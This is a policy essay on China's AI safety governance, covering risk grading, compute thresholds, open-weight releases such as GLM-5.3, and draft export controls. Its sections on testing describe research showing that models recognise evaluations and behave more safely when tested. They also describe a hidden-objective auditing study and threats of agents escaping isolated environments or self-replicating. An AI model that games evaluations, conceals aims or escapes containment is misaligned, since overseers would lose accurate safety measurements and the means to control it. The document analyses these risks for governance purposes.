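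TC260's English text uses only the word "register" for systems above the threshold, but DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) says they would need official assessment and approval before going on the market. Registration would let officials know which powerful models exist, but not refuse one, as they could under an approval system. DLA Piper also describes the proposal as lighter than the existing rules, which it says require approval for all AI systems. Those rules require only certain public services to file, so registration would be a new duty for a laboratory that never releases its model.

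In version 2.0, TC260 instead graded risks by how people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely it is used. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. These levels were already in version 2.0, a year before version 3.0, although OhmyNews presents them as an addition in version 3.0. According to 央广网, version 3.0 puts more emphasis on grading and on matching measures to the level of risk.

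| Term | Where it appears | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and reasoning capacity | Framework 1.0 | None |
| Use, intelligence and scale | Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Five named levels, with no figures in SESEC's summary |
| Share of acceptable chatbot answers | Standard for filing a public service | At least 90 percent |
| Training compute | The EU's AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations |

The exact figures in Chinese standards are for content. Sheehan and Singer call the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

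That standard will have to settle how the three factors combine. Suppose officials score each from 1 to 5, and the hypothetical Hangzhou company uses its hacking model only on its own servers. The model might get 1 for use, 5 for intelligence and 1 for scale. The average is 2.3, which is close to "moderate", but if the highest score decides, the risk is "extremely serious". (The scoring is an illustration and does not come from TC260.)

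The cautious reading has some support in China. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng Chunlu, 2025), a paper from the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, uses the idea of an AI "Chernobyl accident" to argue for safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and redundancy. Averaging a model's scores would defeat the purpose of such a threshold, because a low score for scale could cancel out a catastrophic ability.

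Each level also needs consequences. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers as categories of expected harm, each with a response set in advance. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths counts the same as 100 certain deaths. Nobody has a good estimate of the probability of extreme harms, and a hundredfold error could move a model from the bottom of the scale to the top.

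Chinese researchers also see the lack of a common scale as a problem. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, call the existing classification and grading schemes fragmented. TC260's own documents are an example, with five levels for risks and four for incidents. Jia and colleagues propose high, medium and low ratings based on real security cases. People and AI would analyse the cases together using an adapted version of DREAD, a scoring method from software security. The original method rates, among other things, how much damage an attack does and how easily someone can repeat it. Rating from real cases works well for leaks and jailbreaks, which happen often, but is harder to apply to a loss-of-control catastrophe, because there is no case to analyse.

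### How much computing is a lot?

Training compute is attractive to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and the usual approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, an active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model. The count includes only active parameters because many recent models consist of many "experts", only a few of which process any given token.

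DeepSeek states in its technical report that V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Z.ai also published the number of active parameters and training tokens for GLM-5, which it released in February 2026.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
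| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider then has to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Neither Chinese model reaches that threshold by this estimate, although the European Commission can also designate models below it. British testers found that GLM-5.2 could hack about as well as four-month-old American models. If it took about as much compute to train as GLM-5, the presumption would not have applied to it.

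The definition needs to specify which parameters to count. An official who put V3's total of 671 billion into the formula would get 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is six times the EU threshold instead of a third of it.

Officials could at least check whether the number of operations a developer reports is consistent with its reported chip time. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's main training run. Dividing the run's operations by that time gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, well within what its Nvidia H800 chips can do. A company that understated both its operations and its chip-hours would pass this check, so an inspector would also want records from the data centre.

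The choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. California's law on frontier models uses 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A Chinese threshold at either level would have missed both models in the table. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered both, but as chips get cheaper, more ordinary models would cross it too.

A more serious problem is that a model can become much more capable without any increase in pre-training compute. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and becomes a base model. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason or use tools. Z.ai reportedly left the base model of GLM-5.3 unchanged and used further training to make it good enough at hacking to beat two leading American models in Z.ai's own tests. A threshold based on pre-training compute alone would not distinguish GLM-5.3 from a model with the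 same base but without those skills.

Leaving further training out of a model's compute total used to make little difference. For V3, DeepSeek reported that it took about 5,000 of 2.8 million chip-hours. Developers now use much more compute for further training, and both the EU and California count it. But counting it only solves part of the problem. If Z.ai had used a fifth as much compute for further training as for GLM-5's pre-training, the total would be 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations, still below the EU's threshold. The total would also be the same whatever skills the model practised.

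Compute thresholds also become less useful as methods improve. A developer can build a more capable model with the same amount of compute by using better data or by training on the answers of a stronger model. The models that fall below a fixed threshold will therefore become more capable each year, even if the threshold was well chosen at the start.

### Capability or use?

Regulators could instead set a threshold based on what a model can do. Google DeepMind (2025) does this for its own models with "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. A capability threshold for hacking could have covered GLM-5.3, regardless of what its training cost.

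A threshold based on test results can be applied only when there is a finished model, or at least a saved copy from training, and someone able to test it. If the model is dangerous, it already exists by the time the testers find out. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, so a developer who wants a low score has a reason to put less effort into testing.

Chinese rules mostly regulate AI according to how it is used. OhmyNews contrasts this focus on what AI does with the American debate about how powerful a model is. There are good reasons to regulate use. A mediocre model that controls a chemical plant may be more dangerous than a highly capable one that corrects homework, and officials can see where a company has installed a system without having to measure how capable it is.

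But people won't declare the uses that matter most for extreme risks. A criminal who wants a pathogen will not tell a regulator, and an AI laboratory may call its most powerful agent a coding assistant. A model's use can also change from harmless to dangerous within minutes.

| Threshold | What officials need to know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Parameters, data and chips | Gains from better methods or specialised training |
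| Capability | Results of demanding tests | Abilities the testers did not bring out |
| Use | Where a system runs and for how many people | Secret misuse, and dangerous work inside the laboratory |

Officials could use compute to decide which developers must run tests, and use the test results to decide what else those developers must do. The compute threshold could then be fairly low, because a harmless model above it would only need a test. Officials would add further duties for models used in places such as hospitals and power stations.

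The thresholds for deciding which models to regulate would need frequent revision. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes three framework versions in three years as governance in small, quick steps. A similar schedule would suit the thresholds.

### Why nobody can read a model's aims

An inspector can read an ordinary program to find out what it will do, because a programmer wrote each instruction. A frontier model consists mostly of parameters, hundreds of billions of numbers that training software has gradually adjusted to improve the model's answers. Developers don't write instructions such as "obey the user" into these numbers, and no single parameter holds an aim that an inspector could look up.

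TC260 has made this point since version 1.0, where it referred to the "black-box or grey-box" workings of AI and warned that people may struggle to correct errors or trace their causes. It repeated the warning in very similar terms two years later, in version 3.0. The main remedy it proposed in version 1.0 was more research into explainability.

Version 3.0 also points out that the makers of closed models design the safety mechanisms themselves and that outsiders have trouble auditing them. A law could fix this by giving inspectors access. Weng wants institutions that make algorithms, data flows and human-machine interaction transparent. A rule could force a company to hand over its parameters and training records, but not an explanation that the company itself does not have.

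Researchers have made some progress in looking inside models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which one of the company's smaller models reached its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of steps estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the steps the researchers had traced. They got a satisfying picture of the model's internal steps for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

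*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The teams knew that something was wrong, and a real hidden aim might be much harder to recognise. Still, the experiment is a good reason to let inspectors run their own tests on the parameters, which the Interim Measures do not clearly allow.

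### What a passed test can prove

A single working attack is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but no single test result can show that it lacks one.

Checking that a model is safe is hard partly because test results depend on chance. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10 percent, another team running the same test would have had about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no successes, and could have reported a much more reassuring result.

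More attempts would help. After ten straight failures, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 straight failures. At the $46 per attempt that AISI calculated for GLM-5.2, this would cost about $14,000, which a government could afford and a large developer could afford easily.

Repeating a test does not help if the testers are asking in the wrong way. A model may fail a task because it lacks a tool, because the instructions confuse it, or because its training makes it refuse. An attacker with several months and a better tool could still succeed. Testers therefore give models good tools, switch off safeguards and sometimes train the models on the task, but they cannot try everything, and they cannot test techniques that are invented later.

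Chinese testing institutions recognise these difficulties. In the foreword to its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT wrote that safety testing is harder for AI than for traditional network and data security, that defences are still exploratory, and that traditional management methods are poorly suited to AI. Sheehan and Singer also describe the science of measuring AI safety as immature worldwide. This is a particular problem for China because it hopes to rely on standards and evaluations rather than heavy regulation.

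### Models that recognise a test

A model's failure on a test is even less reassuring if the model recognises that it is being tested. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework mentions this problem. In *Evaluation Faking* (2025), Fan and colleagues at China's Fudan University gave a range of models standard safety tests and searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised the tests. Reasoning models did so 16 percent more often than other models. When the researchers gave a model a basic memory, it became 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test, and its safety score rose by 19 percent.

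The model scored better because it detected the test and changed its behaviour, not because it had become safer. The method probably misses some cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing this down. It may also count some harmless cases, where the output mentions a test but the answer would have been the same anyway.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested this more directly by showing models 1,000 transcripts and asking which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The study dates from mid-2025, and the models it tested were much weaker than today's.

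Tests could greatly understate how often a model helps with dangerous requests if it behaves more safely when it detects a test. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of tests and helps with only 1 percent of the dangerous requests in them, but helps with 20 percent of all other dangerous requests, including those from real users. Testers would measure a rate of 4.8 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20), less than a quarter of the rate in real use. If a regulator allowed 5 percent, the model would pass.

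More realistic tests, such as ones built from records of real work, should reduce the gap. But realism is expensive, and testers cannot use a real power station to check whether an agent would attack one. For now, failing a safety test is stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than passing is that it is safe.

### Acting without full understanding

Regulators do not have to understand a technology completely to control it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a good explanation of how they work, because experience had shown which doses were safe. Tests of AI models are less reliable than drug trials, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better. But much of the danger from AI depends on the accounts, networks and people around the model, which inspectors can examine.

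A Chinese paper, *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, gives this reply a theoretical basis. It sorts safety questions by what anyone could prove about them. Engineers can prove the answers to some questions in advance, such as whether an agent's list of permissions includes access to a bank account. For others, people can only discover a failure after it happens. For example, logs may show that an agent has leaked data, but they can't prove that it never will. For the hardest questions, there may be no reliable way to discover even a failure. The paper argues that AI has not reached this last stage, but that safety work urgently needs to move from proof in advance to control during operation. It recommends isolation, human approval, graded permissions, the ability to undo changes, and a last-resort kill switch.

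Nobody can currently prove that a large model will behave safely in every situation. The mathematics does not show that frontier models cannot be checked, because results of this kind usually concern all possible programs, and engineers can sometimes prove things about a particular one.

The reply also fits the official outlook. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain.

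Reporting and sharing incidents is one place to start. Version 1.0 of the framework already asked service providers to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to the authorities, and called for a system to share this information. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央广网 that industry groups could circulate incident notices and collections of cases. If a model escapes from a test environment through a software flaw, every other laboratory that uses the same software can fix the flaw the day after it is reported, even if nobody yet knows why the model escaped.

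Officials could also regulate access. They could require a developer to run dangerous tests on machines with no outside connection, to limit which employees can copy the parameters, and to keep records of what agents do. An inspector can check all of this. Inspectors can also test a model's safeguards without understanding how the model works internally. For example, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten attack-building tasks and the model refused none of them, which showed that its safeguards were inadequate.

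These controls would reduce the risk considerably, and China could introduce many of them before anyone solves the problem of opacity. They are weakest against the most capable models, which may escape their isolated environments, and isolation becomes more of a drawback once a company wants its agents to do useful work online. Limits on access also work only if the developer still controls every copy of the model.

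## What do open weights change?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close a user's account, add a filter or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it has no such control over other people's copies. Most leading Chinese developers publish weights, so this loss of control affects almost every measure a Chinese regulator might take against extreme risks. In August 2026 one company delayed a release because its model had become so good at hacking. Two months later the government proposed export controls that cover weights, but under the proposal, publishing them would be one of the easiest ways to send them abroad.

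### What publication gives away

A model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to, usually late in training. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, at a small fraction of the original cost. Many companies also filter questions and answers, but those filters are separate programs on the companies' own servers and do not come with the download. Some attackers would not need to retrain the model, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 could help build attacks with its own safeguards in place.

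Open weights also make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a developer learns a month after release that its model gives working instructions for disabling the controllers in water treatment plants. It can fix its own service overnight, but it can't change the copies that others have downloaded. It can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, and a criminal would keep the old one.

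Copies of open-weight models spread quickly. The Hugging Face page for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones. One person may download a model many times, so this is not a count of users. Deleting the page would not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Hardware still limits who can use such a model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte each. Few people own a machine with enough memory, so many would have to rent one, and the provider could cut off a customer it suspected of an attack. But compressed versions need less memory, and a wealthy criminal group can buy its own machines. After publication, the developer can no longer make a decision that covers every copy.

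### Why Beijing supports open release

Official support for open source goes back at least to the five-year plan of 2021. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, the government encouraged institutions to open-source their code because it thought this sped up scientific and technological development. In the same July 2026 Shanghai speech in which he warned about losing control over AI, Xi told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026).

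Open weights appeal to Beijing in large part because they can extend Chinese influence abroad. Trivium China thinks Beijing wants to use the popularity of open Chinese models to bring foreign users onto Chinese technology, and will keep doing so for as long as it can. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open weights help Chinese chipmakers find customers, spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries and offer a hedge against American limits on chips.

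Developers have their own reasons to publish weights. Graham Webster, in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?*, notes that publication helps start-ups attract investors and talent, and that companies with few chips struggle to serve users while training their next model. If the weights are public, others can serve some of those users on their own chips. But The Strategist reports that Moonshot's marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models, while its research team favoured open release.

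Some of the benefits of open weights concern safety. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Defenders can also use it for work that models with stricter guardrails refuse. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests. Investigators have to examine attack code, so guardrails may block them as if they were attackers. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models, although developers of closed models could also do that by vetting defenders.

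### Open models in official texts

TC260 warned early, in version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, that flaws in a foundation model could pass to the models that other companies build on it. The spread of small open-weight models was one of its main reasons for writing version 2.0 a year later. Small models matter because people can run them on ordinary computers, where no provider sees how they are used.

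In version 3.0, TC260 weighs the weaknesses of closed and open models. Closed models are hard for outsiders to audit. Outsiders can examine open models, but nobody can withdraw them. Regulators will therefore prefer open models if they worry mainly about hidden defects and closed models if they worry mainly about misuse.

None of this binds developers, and the Interim Measures probably do not cover the publication of weights. A future AI law might not either. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI noted that both early drafts by scholars listed exemptions for open-source AI, alongside special requirements for systems above a certain size. A broad exemption would exclude most of China's best models from a law meant to cover them.

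### The release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, the company would test the model and strengthen its controls. Only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, up from 24.4 percent for its predecessor. On ExploitGym, a similar test, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai also claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, which most of the world's servers run on.

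Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, although the model's page calls this new skill an "emergent" capability that "developed faster than we expected", which suggests it was unplanned. Z.ai may not have expected the skill to improve so quickly, but it would have expected some improvement from that training.

It presented the release as a service to defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X, and it offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. In the same post, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

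After the two weeks, Z.ai released the full weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the model for almost any purpose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary protection with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of attacks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. His warning may be right even though he has a commercial interest in the matter.

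The page that accompanies the weights does not describe what the partners found or what Z.ai changed. It lists the same CyberGym score as the announcement. Z.ai may have copied the old figure, but if the score applies to the published model, the evaluation did not remove the model's ability to find flaws.

The delay could still have helped, because it gave partners two weeks to look for flaws in their own software before everyone else could use the model. But a hospital may take months to install an update, and a partner cannot repair software it does not maintain.

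A second limit on the delay is that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. A group with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar further training without waiting for Z.ai. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to publish therefore has to consider what others could turn it into, as well as what it can do on release day.

### Did a regulator step in?

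There is no public evidence that a regulator ordered or approved the GLM-5.3 delay. Axios presents the delay as the company's decision, Z.ai's page does not mention an official review, and no Chinese AI rule required such a review.

Shortly before, however, the Commerce Ministry had consulted Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*, which relays a press report from July. Z.ai thus had a reason to show that it could release a model responsibly. That may have influenced the delay, but the timing alone does not prove it.

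Moonshot later limited offensive hacking with its own models. Concordia AI's newsletter of 29 October 2026 included the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense". No Chinese AI rule specifically requires such limits either. Their effect depends on where they apply. A filter on Moonshot's own service would cover everyone who uses Kimi there, while new refusals trained into the model would protect only the versions that include them. Neither would affect copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

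### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23, JT&N counts six that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment, and JT&N still described the list as a draft two days later.

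Companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, a requirement that took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue is in force. It covers sales of the technology, licences for its use abroad and foreign takeovers of its owner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

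Weights clearly count. The restricted items include a large model's weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture, along with methods for making training or use more efficient. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten in some respect, such as performance, safety or how much people use it.

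TC260 has never put figures like these in its frameworks. ChinaTalk, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October and that only four recent ones, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3, the model that worried its own developer, has 753 billion parameters, well below that threshold. It would therefore be covered only if it made a top-ten list or fell under another entry, such as the one on finding software vulnerabilities.

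The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the parameter and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", which China defines roughly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. JT&N treats training on such data as a separate ground for restriction, a reading that makes the controls considerably broader.

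The prohibited items come closest to covering extreme risks. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute lists among them AI with high success rates in generating and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping isolated test environments and replicating itself. If the ministries adopt this entry, it would be China's first binding rule to mention several abilities that could lead to a loss of control.

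AI that helps find vulnerabilities would be restricted, while AI that generates malicious code could be prohibited. Many frontier models can do both, so this distinction will be difficult to apply to general-purpose models. JT&N advises companies to look at a technology's measured performance, actual functions and intended use. An open-weight model has no single intended use, because whoever downloads it can choose one.

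A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained to reporters how the controls would apply to different ways of offering a restricted model abroad. IT之家 reprinted the answers in full.

| Way of offering the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence |
| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
| Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
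| Running it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Access through an API, app or website | Not covered |

For restricted technology, an automatic licence would in most cases let an export "proceed upon registration", according to the English version in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Concordia AI's newsletter of 29 October described the controls in its title as "not the end of open weight". The ministry's answers and the first week of registration support that judgement. On 22 October a social media account of the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

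The draft is also milder than some ideas officials had considered. In July, Reuters reported that officials were discussing restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, as RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises. The Commerce Ministry says it listened to the main companies before writing the proposal.

The arrangement is the wrong way round for preventing catastrophe. A developer would need an ordinary licence to install its model on one foreign bank's servers, where it knows the customer and can put limits in the contract, but would get the easier route if it published the same weights for everyone, including criminals. This makes sense if the government mainly wants to protect valuable technology without giving up the benefits of openness. The spokesperson did cite misuse by "non-state actors or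 malicious entities" and the need to keep AI under human control, but those reasons fit the prohibited items much better than the rest.

An export rule also does not apply when someone in China downloads a model from a Chinese website, however dangerous the model is, because nothing has been exported.

Critics think the main effect will come later. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, argues that exporters still need a licence, even if it is automatic, and that the government can narrow or withdraw the automatic route. Colville agrees that the mechanism gives officials leverage to delay or block releases, though he thinks that for now they mainly want to monitor releases. He also notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. For imported goods, such a licence usually takes ten working days.

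If technology licences took as long, the wait would be two weeks, the same as Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3. Officials could use that time to review test results, but the ministry has not proposed asking for any. For now, the exemption for public technology may speed up releases, because it gives companies a reason to publish powerful models before the catalogue becomes final, as ChinaTalk points out.

### Four ways to handle a dangerous release

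Suppose the hypothetical company in Hangzhou has finished its hacking model and now has to decide what to do with the weights.

A company could copy Z.ai and stage the release. This works best against dangers that defenders can remove in the meantime, such as a flaw in server software. A short delay would achieve little if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because vaccines and protective equipment take far longer than two weeks to develop and distribute.

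Testing before release would be more useful to the company, provided that someone acts on the result. The testers would have to remove the model's refusals and train it further, since attackers can do both. They could also check whether the developer had kept dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned how to culture a virus cannot give instructions for doing so when someone removes its refusals, though an expert could teach it afterwards. Filtering the training data is less useful against hacking, which draws on the ordinary programming skills that customers pay for.

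The company could instead keep the weights private and let only vetted customers use the model. It could then watch for suspicious requests, withdraw access and correct errors for everyone at once. But security researchers at small organisations might fail the vetting, and outside testers would need the company's permission.

A fully closed release to the general public, through a chatbot or an API, keeps most of these controls, though someone still has to enforce them. It also reaches far more people, so millions of users can try to get around the filters. Thieves could still steal the weights, and the company's own staff could use the model internally, a use that Chinese rules largely don't regulate.

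The company might use these options in sequence, starting with vetted access, opening a public service once its filters prove reliable, and publishing the weights when defenders have caught up or equally capable models are already available. ByteDance already publishes some models while keeping others closed. The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open weights, which could similarly separate models by level of risk.

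Supporters of open release often argue that one more open model adds little danger if similar ones are already public, but this holds only if the public models are similar in the ability in question. In Z.ai's comparison on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored about 22 percentage points higher than the next-best Chinese model, Kimi K3, so its release gave the public a stronger tool for building attacks than it had before.

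In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could make open models safer. Preparing society deserves more attention than it gets in debates about release. Faster software updates and better screening of orders for dangerous biological material are among the few protections that still work once a model is public.

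### Would a major incident change Beijing's view?

Beijing has so far accepted the risks of very capable open models. Webster points out that it did not treat the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable danger, and asks what event might change its position. A common answer is a major incident.

There are good reasons to expect a reaction, since Chinese regulators often act once a harm becomes visible and the export system lets them do so quickly. According to a Lawfare article based partly on conversations with AI researchers in China, open models could become powerful hacking tools within months, and neither Beijing nor Washington will probably be happy for everyone to have them.

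Recent incidents have not had that effect. In August, Axios reported that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, but Beijing is unlikely to restrict its own companies to protect Taipei. In the Hugging Face attack, an open Chinese model helped the victim, which officials could reasonably take as an argument for openness. An attack on Chinese hospitals or power stations would probably matter much more to them, especially if investigators traced it to a Chinese model.

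A cyberattack that used an open-weight model might be hard to trace to that model. A chatbot provider has records of an attacker's conversations, but a developer has none if the attacker runs downloaded weights on a private server. Investigators might recover the attack code without learning which model wrote it, and the incident would then count as an ordinary cyberattack.

Even a clear incident would not necessarily lead to closed models. Officials could respond by strengthening China's own defences, or by slowing downloads abroad while Chinese companies kept full access. Trivium China describes Beijing as balancing the competitiveness of its models against cybersecurity and controllability. An incident would change how much weight Beijing gives to cybersecurity and controllability, but competitiveness would still matter.

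The October proposal also shows that the government did not need a catastrophe to start building controls. After a major incident in China, it would more likely tighten the automatic licence than ban open release outright. It could then hold back the next model, but it could not withdraw the one that caused the harm, because those weights would already be public.

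## How does competition, abroad and at home, limit regulation?

Most measures against extreme risks would slow a developer down. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and a permit or a thorough round of tests could take months. A company that waits may lose users and investors to one that doesn't, and a country that makes all its companies wait may fall behind another. In September 2026 a leading American AI executive asked his industry to slow down anyway, but the US and Chinese governments both refused.

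### A race in numbers

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10 points. Each can test its new model for six months or release it at once. If they make the same choice, each gets 5 points. If only one releases at once, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each untested release also brings some risk of a disaster, which lowers each developer's expected score by 2 points, whoever released the model.

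| | B tests first | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| A releases at once | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B tests, A gets 6 points for releasing at once and 5 for testing. If B releases, A gets 1 for releasing and 0 for testing. Either way, A does better by releasing, and so does B. So both release and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 5 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but any numbers in the same order give the same result.

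If two competing companies are both Chinese, the government can require both to test their models, so that neither loses customers to the other by testing. Competition at home is therefore an argument for a common rule. Competition between countries is harder to deal with because no authority governs both China and the United States. A Chinese rule would slow down a Chinese company while its American competitor carried on.

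The table is misleading when most of the damage falls on the side that caused it. Suppose the developer's own side loses 4 points from an untested release and the other side loses nothing. If B tests, A now gets 5 points for testing and 4 for releasing. If B releases, A gets 2 for testing and 1 for releasing. Testing is better for A in both cases, although the total damage is the same as before. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou might well damage Chinese networks first, which gives Beijing a reason to regulate laboratories whatever Washington does. An engineered virus would spread across borders, so the original table describes that case better.

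Safety can also attract customers. In the original table, releasing early gains a developer only 1 point, so both developers would test if banks and hospitals paid a premium worth more than 1 point for tested models. This incentive probably works for faults that customers notice, such as an AI agent leaking their data, but few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses to help somebody else make a nerve agent.

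A government may also expect much less damage than the table assumes. If it expects none, each side gets 5 points whether both test or both release, and neither gains from an agreement. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, so some of their reluctance to slow down may come from optimism about the risk rather than fear of falling behind.

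### Growth and money at home

The central government wants rapid adoption, with a target of 70 percent for agents and similar products by 2027. Local officials have their own reasons to help developers. According to Graylin and colleagues, regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. They offer AI companies office space, some computing power and access to senior officials. A city leader who attracts a successful developer can show results within a year or two, but has no similar way to show that a catastrophe was prevented.

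Central and local governments are also trying to buy shares in start-ups, and DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Ownership could give officials more information about what happens inside a lab, but delaying a release would then reduce the value of the state's own investment.

Developers have little money to spare. Graylin reports that chatbots and other text services earn little in China, and that a growing share of developers' revenue comes from abroad. Companies exhibited more than 100 models at the 2025 World AI Conference, but by 2026 the number had fallen sharply. Graylin also heard that Beijing was willing to restrain the "hyper-competitive" export behaviour that Chinese companies had learned at home.

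Companies in such a market have good reason to keep prices low and release quickly. But nobody has measured whether developers with lower prices or thinner margins do less safety testing. Z.ai's two-week delay also shows that a Chinese company can exercise some caution despite this pressure, at least when it can advertise the reason for the delay.

Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who wrote part of the same collection, argues that regulation has not kept Chinese developers from catching up and sometimes leading. She's right that the rules since 2023 have not ruined the industry. But those rules mostly require content checks, which a company can carry out shortly before launch, so we can't infer much from them about the burden of testing a model for months during training.

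### Do chip controls reduce safety testing?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Practitioners at the 2026 conference told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that developers spent a lot of engineering time adapting models to run on them. He reports that Chinese companies still train most of their frontier models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad.

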